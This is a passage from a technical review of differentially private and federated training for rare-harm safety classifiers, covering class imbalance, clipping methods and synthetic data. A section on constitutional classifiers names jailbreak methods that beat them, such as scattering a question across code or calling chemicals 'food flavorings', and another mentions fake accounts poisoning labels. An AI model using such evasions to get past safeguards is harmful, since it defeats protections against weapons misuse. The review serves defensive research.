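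De Souza Bueno Júnior and colleagues also tested the case where clients hold only hateful sentences that users have reported. F1 was 0.396 without differential privacy and 0.406 with it, both lower than the 0.429 before training. A program that labeled every sentence hateful would score about 0.39, so the classifier had probably learned to flag nearly everything. Privacy noise did not cause this failure, because it also happened without noise.

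The grooming study is the closest to the worked example. Its private training data contained 86 predatory conversations and 15,125 others. If the clients were drawn at random, about 57 of the 10,000 held a predatory conversation, which is still 57 times the rate in the example. User-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ hardly changed the results: recall was 86% with it and 85% without it, and about 3% of harmless conversations triggered a false alarm in both cases.

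One reason for this success is probably the model's small size. Chehbouni and colleagues used a frozen language model to turn each text into 768 numbers and trained only a logistic regression on them, so noise affected fewer than 800 parameters. They also gave every client the same 20 "warm-up" examples, half of them grooming, and treated these as public. A classifier trained on the shared examples alone caught 98% of grooming conversations but wrongly flagged 24% of harmless ones. The model may therefore have learned mainly what harmless chats look like from the private data. The result is good evidence that private federated training can reduce false alarms, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to recognize a harm that few users have encountered.

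### A federated method for rare classes

Some methods address data in which certain classes are both rare overall and missing from most devices. *FedLTLib* (Lin and Wang, 2026) compared 13 methods without differential privacy. In one of its hardest tests, 20 clients held pictures from 100 classes, and the largest class had 100 times as many pictures as the smallest. The table shows accuracy for six of the methods.

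| Method | Sent to the server besides the model update | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Nothing | 61.2% | 6.1% |
| FedETF | Nothing | 51.9% | 6.7% |
| RUCR | Nothing | 60.3% | 7.8% |
| CCVR | Statistics of each class's features | 61.7% | 10.8% |
| FedIC | Predictions or class averages | 35.2% | 23.2% |
| FedYoYo | Estimated class shares | 67.5% | 26.4% |

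The two methods that did best on rare classes both require extra information from clients. Lin and Wang list another method, FedLoGe, as sending nothing extra, and it reached 15.1% on rare classes. But their estimate of how much data it communicates includes one number per class, and Yan and colleagues say it uses clients' class distributions.

FedYoYo, which Yan and colleagues developed, works as follows.

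1. Each device estimates the share of its data in each class. Similar examples count for less, so ten near-identical pictures count about as much as one.
2. The device sends these shares to the server, which averages them across devices and returns the result. The device then mixes the average with its own shares to get a share $\pi_y$ for each class $y$.
3. During training, the device calculates the probability of each class from the model's score $f_y$ as
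$$p_y = \frac{\pi_y\, e^{f_y/T}}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, e^{f_j/T}},$$
where $T$ is a constant. If crises have a share of 1% and harmless messages 99%, the term $e^{f_y/T}$ must be 99 times larger for a crisis to reach even odds. The model therefore learns to give rare classes higher scores.
4. The device makes a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each picture. If the model labels the light copy correctly, training pushes its prediction for the heavy copy towards the same answer. This gets more use out of each rare example.
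5. The device sends its trained model to the server, which averages the models as usual.

In a safety classifier, the second step would reveal to the server which users had a crisis conversation, because only their devices would report a share above zero. The statistics that CCVR sends could reveal even more, because if a device has only one example of a class, the class average is that example's own features. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the privacy concern and suggest adding noise to the uploaded shares, but do not report testing this.

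The size of the error depends heavily on where the noise is added. Suppose each of the million devices in the worked example reports whether it has a relevant conversation, and sometimes gives the wrong answer so that its report satisfies $\varepsilon = 1$. The server's estimate of the total would typically be off by about 960, making it useless when the true total is 100. If the server instead receives the exact total through secure aggregation and adds noise before releasing it, the typical error is about 1.4. Each device can keep its own shares private, because FedYoYo uses them only for training on that device.

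Overall class shares are therefore easy to protect if users trust the server to add the noise, but the model updates would still need their own clipping and noise. Lin and Wang call private federated learning for long-tailed data an open challenge. *CAPT* (2025) criticises earlier methods for training models from scratch, but most safety classifiers start from a pretrained language model, so results for text may be better than for these pictures.

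### Labels that nobody can check

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company running the service cannot pool conversations or ask its staff to label them. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, recommends that social media and encrypted services test ten techniques, including federated learning. As an example of how federated learning can be implemented, it cites research by the team behind the tweet simulation.

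Stockwell and colleagues warn that federated learning needs enough data on each kind of harm and relies on users to flag harmful content. Users also define harm in different ways, which makes the labels inconsistent. The researchers want experienced moderators to decide borderline cases, but moderators cannot check training labels on conversations that never leave a phone.

User reports may be least reliable for some of the gravest harms. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that grooming victims often trust the abuser and may not recognise the manipulation. Someone becoming delusional is also unlikely to label their own conversation as a sign of delusion.

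Attackers can send misleading labels too. In the worked example, 100 fake accounts that labelled similar conversations as harmless could cancel out all 100 real users. Clipping would limit the influence of each fake account and each real user equally.

Averaging helps when mistakes are random. Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, studied 50 servers on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. Each server trained a classifier on 128 labelled posts. When each server exchanged models with two similar servers, the average F1 score for harmful and harmless posts rose from 0.63 to 0.71. After the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the shared classifiers still beat the separate ones by 14.5%.

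Opposite definitions of harm did more damage. When a quarter of the servers swapped the labels for harmful and harmless posts, F1 on the other servers fell by 8.2%, though sharing was still better than training alone. When half of the servers swapped them, sharing was worse than training alone. These tests used automatic labels for a broad class that covered 7.5% of posts. A harm with only a few examples provides far fewer labels to average, so the same rate of mistakes would probably do more damage.

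### Examples that no central dataset contains

Federated training can still be worthwhile if the relevant conversations exist only on users' devices. Public datasets on grooming consist of chats between offenders and adults who posed as children to catch them. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, these chats differ from real ones and lack features such as overt persuasion and sexual extortion. Federated training caught 78% of grooming conversations and central training caught 83% when both used the same data and flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The loss of five percentage points could be worth accepting for access to real cases, provided that somebody can label them.

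Google has shown on a large scale that private analysis can find words missing from its central records. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words for its keyboard in two days. Phones encrypt words that are not in their dictionary and upload them to secure hardware, which can decrypt them only for an approved program. The privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, per device per week. An earlier method, which added noise on each phone, took weeks and often failed to find new words in languages with few users.

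The program adds noise to each word's count and releases only words above a threshold, to keep uncommon private words hidden. With $\delta$ at one in a billion and one word per device, the standard threshold for this $\varepsilon$ would be about 20 devices. The program would almost certainly find a new word for a danger if all 100 users in the worked example used it, but if each used a different word, it would almost certainly find none of them.

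## Correcting for rare classes within a privacy budget

A team whose training data contain 100 harmless messages for every crisis message has several standard remedies if privacy is no concern. It can copy the crisis messages, generate similar ones, train several models on random parts of the data, or count mistakes on crisis messages more heavily. Each remedy can change how much one person's message influences the classifier, and Rosenblatt and colleagues worked out how that affects a privacy guarantee. Most of the remedies become unusable, and the one that does not weaken the guarantee helps less than it first appears to.

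### Copies, blends and votes

To balance such a dataset by copying, the team has to include each crisis message 100 times. Removing one patient's message then removes 100 training examples, so a method with $\varepsilon = 1$ per example guarantees only $\varepsilon = 100$ for the message. In general, adding a total of $N$ copies, spread evenly across $n_1$ originals, multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $\lceil N/n_1 \rceil + 1$.

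The team could still reach $\varepsilon = 1$ overall by training at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per copy. By the formula of Abadi and colleagues, this takes about 100 times as much noise, which cancels the hundredfold increase in the crisis messages' combined gradient. Copying therefore doesn't lift the rare class above the noise at all. It only makes the common class harder to learn. (Copies also leak more in practice, as Hughes and colleagues found.)

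The widely used method SMOTE blends rare examples instead of copying them. It picks a rare example, finds its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other rare examples, chooses one of these at random, and places a new example at a random point on the line between the two. One rare example can be a near neighbour of many others and so influence many of the new examples. The maximum number of others is related to how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size, and it grows exponentially with the number of features.

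For a dataset with 25 features and $k = 5$, Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that SMOTE raises $\varepsilon$ from 1 to about 213, even if it only doubles the rare class. To end at $\varepsilon = 1$, a team would have to train at $\varepsilon = 0.0047$. The true privacy loss is probably higher. The figure of 213 uses the average number of new examples that one record affects, and the settings used to calculate it make the theorem's $\delta$ exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees no privacy. The paper's worst-case formula, which needs no $\delta$, gives about 1,100.

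Text classifiers often represent a message as several hundred numbers. With that many features, the geometric limit is too large to matter, so in the worst case one message influences every new example. If Cerebral had used SMOTE to double its 225 crisis messages, $\varepsilon$ could have grown by a factor of 226.

Bagging trains many simple models, each on a random sample of the data, and takes a majority vote. Earlier researchers had suggested that the random sampling makes bagging private without added noise. The $\delta$ in their guarantee is the probability that a given record appears in at least one sample. If ten models each draw 100 messages with replacement from Cerebral's 721, that probability is 75%. To get $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records, the models would have to draw fewer than one example in total.

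A team can instead train each of the simple models privately and divide the budget among them. On subsets of a mammography dataset, this did worse than a single private logistic regression at every size and imbalance tested. Each model got a small share of the budget. Training each model on a small sample uses less of the budget, but it also gives the model fewer rare examples to learn from.

### Weighting mistakes on the rare class

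Giving crisis messages more weight in DP-SGD uses no extra privacy budget because the weight is applied before clipping. The training program multiplies the error on each crisis message by a weight $w$, which also multiplies the message's gradient by $w$, and then clips the gradient to a length of at most $C$. One message can therefore change the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, however large the weight, so the required noise is the same.

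For the same reason, clipping can cancel the weight, as Cairney-Leeming and colleagues warned. With $C = 1$ and $w = 10$, a gradient of length 0.05 gets the full tenfold increase, but one of length 0.5 only doubles, and one longer than 1 gains nothing. The weight therefore helps least with the messages that the classifier gets most wrong, because they have the longest gradients.

Clipping interferes less with weighting the common class down. In the MNIST experiment with few 8s, a common digit's gradients had a length of about 11, and a weight of 0.01 would shorten them to 0.11, well below the clipping limit of 1. The common digit's total pull in a batch would fall from 28 to about 3, close to the 2.3 of the 8s. Discarding most of the common examples at random has a similar effect, but a safety classifier needs many harmless examples to keep false alarms rare. Neither approach strengthens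 the rare class relative to the noise, which stays the same.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar approach on the same digits, as a baseline for their own method. They multiplied each clipped gradient by a weight that was larger for smaller classes, and scaled the noise to the largest weight. The loss of accuracy from privacy fell from 68 points to 15 on the 8s, and rose from 7 to 15 on the 2s. Better balance may explain only part of the gain, because the learning rate was probably too low and the weights also made the steps for the 8s about 11 times larger.

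Weights that depend on the private data use up some of the privacy budget. If a team computes them from exact class counts, a change to one label slightly changes the weight of every other example, a case that the proofs by Rosenblatt and colleagues do not cover. A noisy count would solve this using little of the budget, unless the class has only a handful of examples.

Weighting can also raise recall without making the classifier any better at telling the classes apart. On the mammography data, without privacy, weighting raised a logistic regression's recall from 40% to 73% and cut its precision from 80% to 27%, while the AUC rose only from 0.90 to 0.91. On a dataset about the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, recall rose from 0% to 63% while the AUC stayed at 0.81. Lowering the decision threshold, which a team can do after training, would have had much the same effect.

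### A comparison on eight datasets

Rosenblatt and colleagues compared four private methods on eight small tabular datasets. The table gives the size of each dataset and the recall of two weighted models trained without privacy.

| Dataset | Examples | Common examples per rare one | Rare examples (approx.) | Features | Recall, logistic regression | Recall, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
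| ecoli | 336 | 8.6 | 35 | 7 | 61% | 13% |
| abalone | 4,177 | 9.7 | 390 | 10 | 63% | 7% |
| car_eval_34 | 1,728 | 12 | 133 | 21 | 100% | 94% |
| solar_flare_m0 | 1,389 | 19 | 69 | 32 | 44% | 6% |
| car_eval_4 | 1,728 | 26 | 64 | 21 | 100% | 90% |
| yeast_me2 | 1,484 | 28 | 51 | 8 | 37% | 9% |
| mammography | 11,183 | 42 | 260 | 6 | 73% | 19% |
| abalone_19 | 4,177 | 130 | 32 | 10 | 25% | 20% |

They trained each private method at $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, with ten random splits of the data, and did not tune the private models. They report the private results as average ranks over all datasets and budgets, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

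| Private method | AUC | F1 | Recall | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, then decision trees | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| Logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Weighted logistic regression | 3.19 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Weighted neural network | 2.89 | 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.37 |

Weighted logistic regression had the best average rank for recall and the worst for AUC. This fits the pattern in non-private training, where weighting mostly led the model to flag more examples. The lead in recall is also tiny, and none of these measures holds the false-positive rate fixed. The AUC ranks are probably more informative for a safety team, although AUC is an imperfect measure.

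The neural network's poor results are weak evidence about the effect of privacy, because it also did badly without privacy. The weighted network trained without privacy found at most 20% of the rare cases on six of the eight datasets, and on two of them its AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that private neural networks are poorly suited to small, imbalanced tables because the rare examples are so sparse. This network was a transformer trained from scratch on a few hundred to a few thousand rows. A language model already trained on a vast amount of text starts from a much better position.

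The winning method, GEM, generates private synthetic data and uses its whole privacy budget to measure the original data. It selects a set of summary statistics, such as how often certain values occur together, and measures them with added noise. It then fits a small neural network that produces artificial records matching those noisy statistics. The remaining steps are post-processing and involve no clipping or added noise. The team can generate as many rare records as common ones and train any ordinary model on them, in this case XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

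This worked best, and most steadily at small $\varepsilon$, on the mammography and abalone data, which have the most rare examples. A balanced synthetic dataset contains no more information about the rare class than the noisy statistics do, so generating 5,000 artificial crises from 35 real ones does not replace 5,000 real ones. GEM also took more than 50 hours of computing, and it works only on data with few features. Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend weighted logistic regression where there are too many features for synthetic data, which would include most representations of text. (Generating private synthetic text requires different methods.)

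### Changing how DP-SGD clips

The other remedies alter DP-SGD itself. Some of them require group labels, and in a safety classifier the harm category can often serve as the label. Atypical cases within a category usually have no label of their own, so only the methods that work without group labels can help them.

| Method | What it changes | Needs group labels | Extra privacy budget |
|---|---|---|---|
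| DPSGD-F | Sets a clipping limit for each group | Yes | About 0.01 of ε in the authors' tests |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | Shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor | No | A little, to adjust the factor |
| Larger batches | Uses more examples per step | No | None, if the noise is set for the same ε |
| DP-AdamBC | Corrects the optimiser's estimates for the noise | No | None |
| Group-robust training | Concentrates on the group with the highest error | Yes | Some, to protect the group errors |

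DPSGD-F, which Xu and colleagues designed, gives a higher clipping limit to groups whose gradients are often long. At each step, group $k$ gets the limit

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{m_k/b_k}{m/b}\right),$$

where $C_0$ is a base limit, $m_k/b_k$ is the share of the group's gradients in the batch that are longer than $C_0$, and $m/b$ is the same share for the whole batch. If 90% of crisis gradients exceed a base limit of 1, compared with 30% of all gradients, crises get a limit of 4 and a typical group gets about 2. The method scales the noise to the largest limit, so the overall guarantee holds. It also adds noise to the counts in the formula, which is what the extra 0.01 of $\varepsilon$ pays for.

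On the digit dataset with few 8s, at $\varepsilon = 6.55$, DPSGD-F cut the accuracy lost to privacy from 68.1 points to 4.3 on the 8s and from 7.1 to 2.8 on the 2s. Most of the improvement on the 8s did not require group labels. The highest clipping limit DPSGD-F gave any digit was about 3, and ordinary DP-SGD with a limit of 3 for every digit lost 20.1 points on the 8s. Raising the limit for every digit therefore accounts for about 48 of the 64 points recovered, and setting separate limits accounts for about 16.

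Even the 16 points are slightly surprising, given the noise on the counts. With the paper's settings, the noise had a standard deviation of 8, while the average batch contained only 2.3 images of the digit 8. The limit for the 8s must have been very erratic from one step to the next.

DPSGD-F also helped on census records. On the Dutch data with few women, it reduced the accuracy lost to privacy from 24.0 points to 4.4 for women and from 8.6 to 2.8 for men. The baseline that weights groups only by size overcorrected, making the model 2.5 points more accurate for women than without privacy and 14.2 points less accurate for men. On the Adult data, where the larger group had the longer gradients, weighting by size had no effect.

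DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which Esipova and colleagues developed from an existing algorithm, needs no group labels. Ordinary clipping at a limit of 1 shortens gradients of length 110 and 11 to the same length. DPSGD-Global-Adapt instead divides both by 110, giving lengths of 1 and 0.1, so the rare example's gradient stays ten times as long. The effect is close to weighting the common digits by 0.01 before ordinary clipping, but nobody has to specify which digits are common. The method could therefore also help a model detect a crisis with unusual phrasing inside a common category. It raised accuracy on the 8s from 26.3% to 65.5% at the same $\varepsilon$.

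If every gradient is divided by the length of the longest one, a single mislabelled message with a gradient of length 10,000 would make all the others too small to detect over the noise. A practical version therefore has to clip the few longest gradients in the usual way and adjust the scaling factor during training.

Adjusting the clipping limit during training can hurt rare classes. As a model learns the common class, most gradients get shorter, and a limit that follows the typical length falls with them. Gradients from the rare class are still long, so the falling limit removes more and more of their extra length. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) treats the method of Esipova and colleagues as the best available and proposes setting a minimum for the limit.

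### Batches, optimisers and the worst group

Larger batches help until the noise multiplier $\sigma$ rises above about 1, and the signal-to-noise ratio over a whole run roughly limits their total benefit. If each of $T$ steps uses the whole dataset, setting $\sigma = \sqrt{T}$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 4.4$ for $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The ratio for $n_r$ rare examples is then at most $n_r$, so twenty crisis messages give a ratio of at most 20, however long the team trains.

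In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's run with 500 images of the digit 8, the same calculation gave a ratio of about 330. Using every image at every step would have raised it to about 600 at the same $\varepsilon$, but would have required more than 200 times as much computing per step. This gain is useful, but a company would get a similar one from twice as many rare examples.

DP-AdamBC, the version of private Adam that subtracts the known variance of the noise, uses even less of the privacy budget. The subtraction restores some of Adam's usual help for rare classes. Tang and colleagues report gains in training accuracy of about 8 and 5 percentage points on the least frequent classes. The first gain is the rise to 9.5% on the artificial classes with eight examples each. The second is on handwritten digits divided into 330 classes, where the method reached 11.5% on the rarest, compared with 6.3%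 for ordinary private Adam.

When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to predict the next token (a word or part of one), all the private optimisers did about equally badly on the rarest tokens. When they halved the noise on the artificial data, ordinary private Adam learned the rare classes about as well as the corrected version. They ran the artificial-data comparisons to $\varepsilon = 28$, which gives almost no formal protection. The correction is worth using because it uses no extra privacy budget, but it probably won't help a model learn a category with eight examples.

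Clipping does not cancel group-robust training, because the method in effect gives zero weight to every group except the one with the highest error. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that the method works only if something prevents a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Once every group's training error is close to zero, no group stands out. Hansen and colleagues argue that privacy noise prevents this, which would explain why the method worked better with privacy than without it. On the celebrity photographs, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 51 points without privacy and 6 points at $\varepsilon = 0.99$.

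Those figures imply a large improvement for the rarest group, the blond men. At the same $\varepsilon$, accuracy on the worst group was at most 23% with ordinary private training and at least 82% with group-robust training. However, overall accuracy fell from 93.2% to 87.3%, and because accuracy ended up so similar across the groups, the model must have labelled at least 7% of the dark-haired people as blond. A safety classifier that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless conversations would be useless at scale. Hansen and colleagues do not report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so part of the improvement may come from a shift in the threshold.

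The method was also unreliable on text. For American product reviews, the smallest text dataset tested, F1 fell from 0.90 without privacy to 0.57 at $\varepsilon = 10.7$ and 0.34 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Ordinary private training scored 0.82 and 0.67 at those budgets. On the only task without a pretrained model, predicting share-price volatility from recordings of company calls, privacy widened the gap between groups under both kinds of training.

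The stated $\varepsilon$ may also be too low. The group errors that steer the training are computed from private examples, so a full privacy guarantee has to cover them too, for instance through added noise. Hansen and colleagues use a standard DP-SGD program and don't mention adding such noise in their description of the method.

### A larger ε for the rare group

DPSGD-F makes accuracy more even across groups partly by giving some groups weaker privacy than others. Every group's gradients get the same noise, so a group with a lower clipping limit has stronger privacy. For example, if the limit is 3 for crisis messages and 1.5 for harmless ones, then by the approximation of Xu and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ is about 3 for the harmless messages when it is 6 for the crisis messages. Everyone gets at least the announced protection, but people in crisis get only that minimum. A team could also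 deliberately set a larger $\varepsilon$ for the rarest harms.

The simple classifier that puts a threshold halfway between two class averages illustrates the trade-off between privacy and recall, since each average can have its own privacy budget. With 50 crisis messages at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, noise made the classifier miss more than half of all crises about a quarter of the time. By the same formula, raising $\varepsilon$ to 5 for the crisis messages would keep recall between about 75% and 91% in nearly every run. But someone who starts at even odds on whether a patient's message was in the training data could then become 99.3% sure, compared with 62% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

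One argument for unequal budgets is that equal ones can put the messages of people in crisis at some risk of exposure while adding so much noise that the classifier learns almost nothing from them. If the service uses these messages at all, it should at least learn to recognise the danger. Protection under DP-SGD is also uneven already, as Yu and colleagues showed with cats and automobiles, and explicit budgets would make the differences deliberate and open to examination. In addition, real attacks usually achieve less than a given $\varepsilon$ permits.

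However, the people who would get the weakest protection have the most to lose from exposure, and examples from small classes already tend to leak more. Past patients also bear the extra risk, while the better detection mostly helps future ones. The patients could not have agreed to this risk when they wrote, because a reviewer decides only afterwards that a message belongs to the less protected group.

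Unequal privacy budgets can reveal a message's label. Suppose harmless messages have $\varepsilon = 1$ and crisis messages have $\varepsilon = 8$. An attacker with a 5% false-positive rate can identify at most 13.6% of the harmless training messages, but the guarantee would not prevent the attacker from identifying nearly every crisis message. Confidently identifying a message as training data would then be evidence that someone had judged its writer to be in danger, which is the fact that most needs protecting.

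The case against raising $\varepsilon$ seems stronger, at least until a team has tried everything that leaves it unchanged. A higher clipping limit for every digit recovered 48 points on the 8s without weakening privacy, so a team that had raised $\varepsilon$ instead would have exposed people unnecessarily. Once the training is well tuned, the remaining privacy error depends mainly on the number of rare examples multiplied by their $\varepsilon$. In the threshold classifier, 500 crisis messages at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ have the same privacy error as 50 at $\varepsilon = 5$. Finding ten times as many examples therefore reduces the error from noise as much as raising $\varepsilon$ tenfold, without weakening anyone's guarantee.

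## Using public, synthetic and consented data for rare harms

A developer can offset privacy noise without collecting more crisis messages from private conversations. They can start from a model already trained on public data, generate artificial examples, or ask people to donate real ones. Differential privacy limits only what a classifier learns from the protected records, so if other data cover a rare harm well, privacy barely reduces the classifier's ability to detect it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that privately trained classifiers must be worst at detecting the most severe harms.

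It is hard to know whether public, synthetic or consented data cover a rare harm as it really occurs. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) sorts synthetic data by how much they depend on assumptions about the truth. Transformed data are altered versions of collected records, augmented data use assumptions to fill out a collected dataset, and simulated data come almost entirely from background knowledge. A classifier trained on simulated crises therefore depends heavily on assumptions about what a crisis looks like.

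### Public pretraining and chest X-rays

The private X-ray network that Suriyakumar and colleagues trained did no better than guessing. Berrada, De and colleagues did much better on two other X-ray collections in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023). They trained a 72-million-parameter network on 14 million public images, then fine-tuned it on the X-rays with DP-SGD. The table gives the AUC.

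| X-ray collection | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 224,000 images | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 377,000 images | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

Besides pretraining, they used very large batches, tuned the noise carefully and averaged the parameters over many steps. They considered it most important to make the network train well without batch normalisation, a common component that mixes information between examples and so cannot be combined with DP-SGD.

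Berrada and colleagues then compared the AUC for groups of patients, defined by age, sex and race, with the AUC for all patients. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the private model's gaps were about the same as the ordinary model's. The differences between the two models varied more for small groups but averaged close to zero for groups of all sizes. The researchers suspect that earlier studies found wider gaps because their private models performed poorly. The results on digits fit this explanation, since a better clipping limit removed most of the loss there. Berrada and colleagues also found similar gaps in models trained from scratch on smaller datasets, so pretraining may not explain why the gaps were small.

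These are groups of patients rather than findings. Fluid in the lungs looks much the same in men and women, so a network can learn to recognise it in one group from pictures of the other. It can't learn a rare finding from pictures of other findings in the same way. The result is therefore weak evidence about rare categories of harm. Berrada and colleagues also warn that a group may need some minimum size to avoid a larger loss, and they note that the privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining data.

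Pretraining might help less when the private data differ a lot from the public data. Xu and Chen trained networks on upright pictures and then fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of their larger network fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees. They give no figures for ordinary fine-tuning on the same rotated pictures, so some of the drop may not be due to privacy. Private fine-tuning worked well on X-rays, even though they differ more from photographs than a rotated picture differs from the original. The variety of the 14 million pretraining images may matter more than their resemblance to the private ones.

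The evidence for text is more limited. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no per-class results for private fine-tuning of large language models. The closest paper, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), measures stereotypes. Private training reduced stereotyping when the models scored sentences, but not consistently in other tasks such as answering questions.

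The average accuracy of privately fine-tuned models is improving, at least when training time is short. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compares private methods on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another. After about 27 minutes of training, a small language model reached 42% accuracy with a standard method and 71% with a new method that filters out some of the noise. Average accuracy could rise like this while recall on a rare class stayed at zero. To show that pretraining covers rare harms, a team would have to fine-tune the same model with and without privacy and compare recall on each category of harm at the same false-positive rate.

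### Weapons classifiers trained from a written policy

Developers don't need private examples of weapons-related harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its first classifiers of this kind.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, buying or purifying restricted chemicals is on the first list, and explaining school chemistry is on the second.
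2. A language model without safety training writes requests on every topic, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Programs translate and reword the examples and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
5. The team adds ordinary harmless requests, which it collected from contractors and not from users.
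6. The team fine-tunes a language model to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

In automated tests, the chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On live traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points.

This method removes scarcity as a problem of numbers. The training and test data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier built in a similar way, contain about 441,000 harmful prompts and 603,000 harmless ones written to be close to the boundary. It also nearly removes the privacy problem. No user wrote the harmful examples, so deleting any user's conversations would leave them unchanged. (The exception is anything the generating model retained from its own training.)

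Synthetic data works for weapons partly because experts can specify what is dangerous. For a nuclear classifier, Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of warning signs, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). To protect the agency's secrets and users' privacy, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, as Anthropic explains. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

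Those figures give only limited reassurance about false alarms. If every error was a dangerous prompt that the classifier missed, about 73% of the prompts must have been dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300 prompts in total, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still produce no false alarms in 80 prompts. Anthropic says that early data suggest the classifier works well on real conversations. However, *Anthropic scanning Claude chats for DIY nuke queries* quotes the company as saying that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, a kind of mistake that the test had not shown.

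The best test of whether a policy covers rare, dangerous cases is to pay people to get past the classifier, because they try things its designers did not think of. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers beat the earlier system by scattering a question across a computer program, or by getting the chatbot to call chemicals "food flavorings". The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. A newer classifier that reads each reply together with the request had two in 226,000. If the two systems were equally weak, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about a quarter of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. Either way, as long as attackers keep finding new kinds of attack, the training data do not cover all the rare, dangerous cases.

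### Harms that are hard to invent

A team that writes its own examples of self-harm, grooming or abuse has no good equivalent of a bounty program for finding out what it has missed. Bounty participants may try thousands of phrasings, but people in a suicidal crisis don't. Expertise also helps less, because a clinician can't list all the ways a patient might say that they want to die, whereas a chemist can list the steps that make a request dangerous. Cerebral's keyword list, a small policy written in advance, missed "tired of being alive".

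Role-play has the same weakness, for example in the public grooming chats where adults posed as children. Conversations involving delusion or emotional dependence may be even harder to invent realistically, because a single message can look ordinary and the danger is in how the person changes over weeks. A language model asked to write one would probably produce the dramatic version that appears in news reports.

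Artificial text may also mislead a classifier through its style. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) starts from evidence that text written by language models has a distinctive vocabulary and structure, and proposes that classifiers trained on such text become more confident about artificial messages and less confident about real ones. A crisis classifier with this flaw would have high recall on held-out artificial crises and lower recall on real patients' messages. If the team also chose its threshold using artificial messages, it would be too high for real ones.

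A team with some real cases could run a fair test by training one classifier on invented cases and another on the same number of real ones, then running both on real cases that neither had used. The team must compare the classifiers at the same false-positive rate, separately for each category. If the first classifier misses cases that the second one catches, clinicians can read those cases to see what the invented examples lacked.

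### How private synthetic text is made

A team with some real cases can also use them to train a text generator under differential privacy, then train its classifier on the generator's output. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's version.

1. Train a language model on public text, after cutting out any passage of 50 or more tokens that also appears in the private data. Their model had about 8 billion parameters.
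2. Put a short prefix before each private text, naming the task and the label. For a film review, the label might be "negative".
3. Fine-tune the model with DP-SGD to predict the text from the prefix. The training ignores errors on the prefix itself, so the model does not have to learn that part from noisy gradients.
4. Choose a label at random, give the model the prefix and let it write. Repeat until there are at least as many artificial texts as real ones.
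5. Train an ordinary classifier on the artificial texts.

Only the third step trains a model on the private texts, and everything after it is post-processing. The team can read the artificial texts, keep them for years and train as many classifiers on them as it likes.

The number of parameters trained in the third step matters a great deal. Kurakin and colleagues compared retraining the whole model to using LoRA, which trained about 20 million added parameters. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-based classifiers, all tested on real text.

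| Test data | Real text, no privacy | Real text, DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Synthetic, whole model retrained, ε = 1 | Synthetic, LoRA, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 93.7% | 88.6% | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.6% | 94.3% | 84.1% | 95.5% |
| AG News articles | 93.7% | 89.8% | 65.7% | 89.4% |

With LoRA, training on artificial text did about as well as private training on the real text, and slightly better on the reviews. The likely reason is that the generator contributes what it learned from public text. A simpler classifier with no pretraining of its own gained much more from the artificial text, rising from 69.3% to 87.6% on the film reviews.

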